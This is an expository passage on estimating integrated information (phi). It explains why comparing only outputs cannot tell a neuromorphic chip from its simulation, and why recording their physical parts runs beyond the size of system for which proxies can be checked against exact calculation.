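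In *Estimations of Integrated Information Based on Algorithmic Complexity and Dynamic Querying*, Hernández-Espinosa, Zenil and colleagues (2019) instead collect a system's responses to every possible input and look for short rules that reproduce them. If the inputs and responses are those of the model neurons, this method again gives the same rules for the chip and the simulation.

Recordings from inside a system can reveal differences that don't appear in its outputs. He and colleagues compared a network with feedback, whose φs was 0.28 ibits, with a one-way chain whose φs was zero. At a delay of two time steps, the two gave identical outputs for the same inputs, so no number of trials that compared only outputs could distinguish them. Recording one interior unit reached odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials, and recording all four took about four trials.

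To compare a chip with its simulation, an experimenter has to use physical parts as the interior units, because the model neurons match by design and recording more of them would not distinguish the two. The experimenter would have to set and read capacitors, comparators and packet registers on the chip, and memory cells and processor registers in the laptop running the simulation. At that level the two machines have different transition tables, so a measure of integration can give them different values. But even four model neurons involve dozens or hundreds of physical parts, well beyond the dozen or so units for which anyone can check a proxy against an exact calculation.
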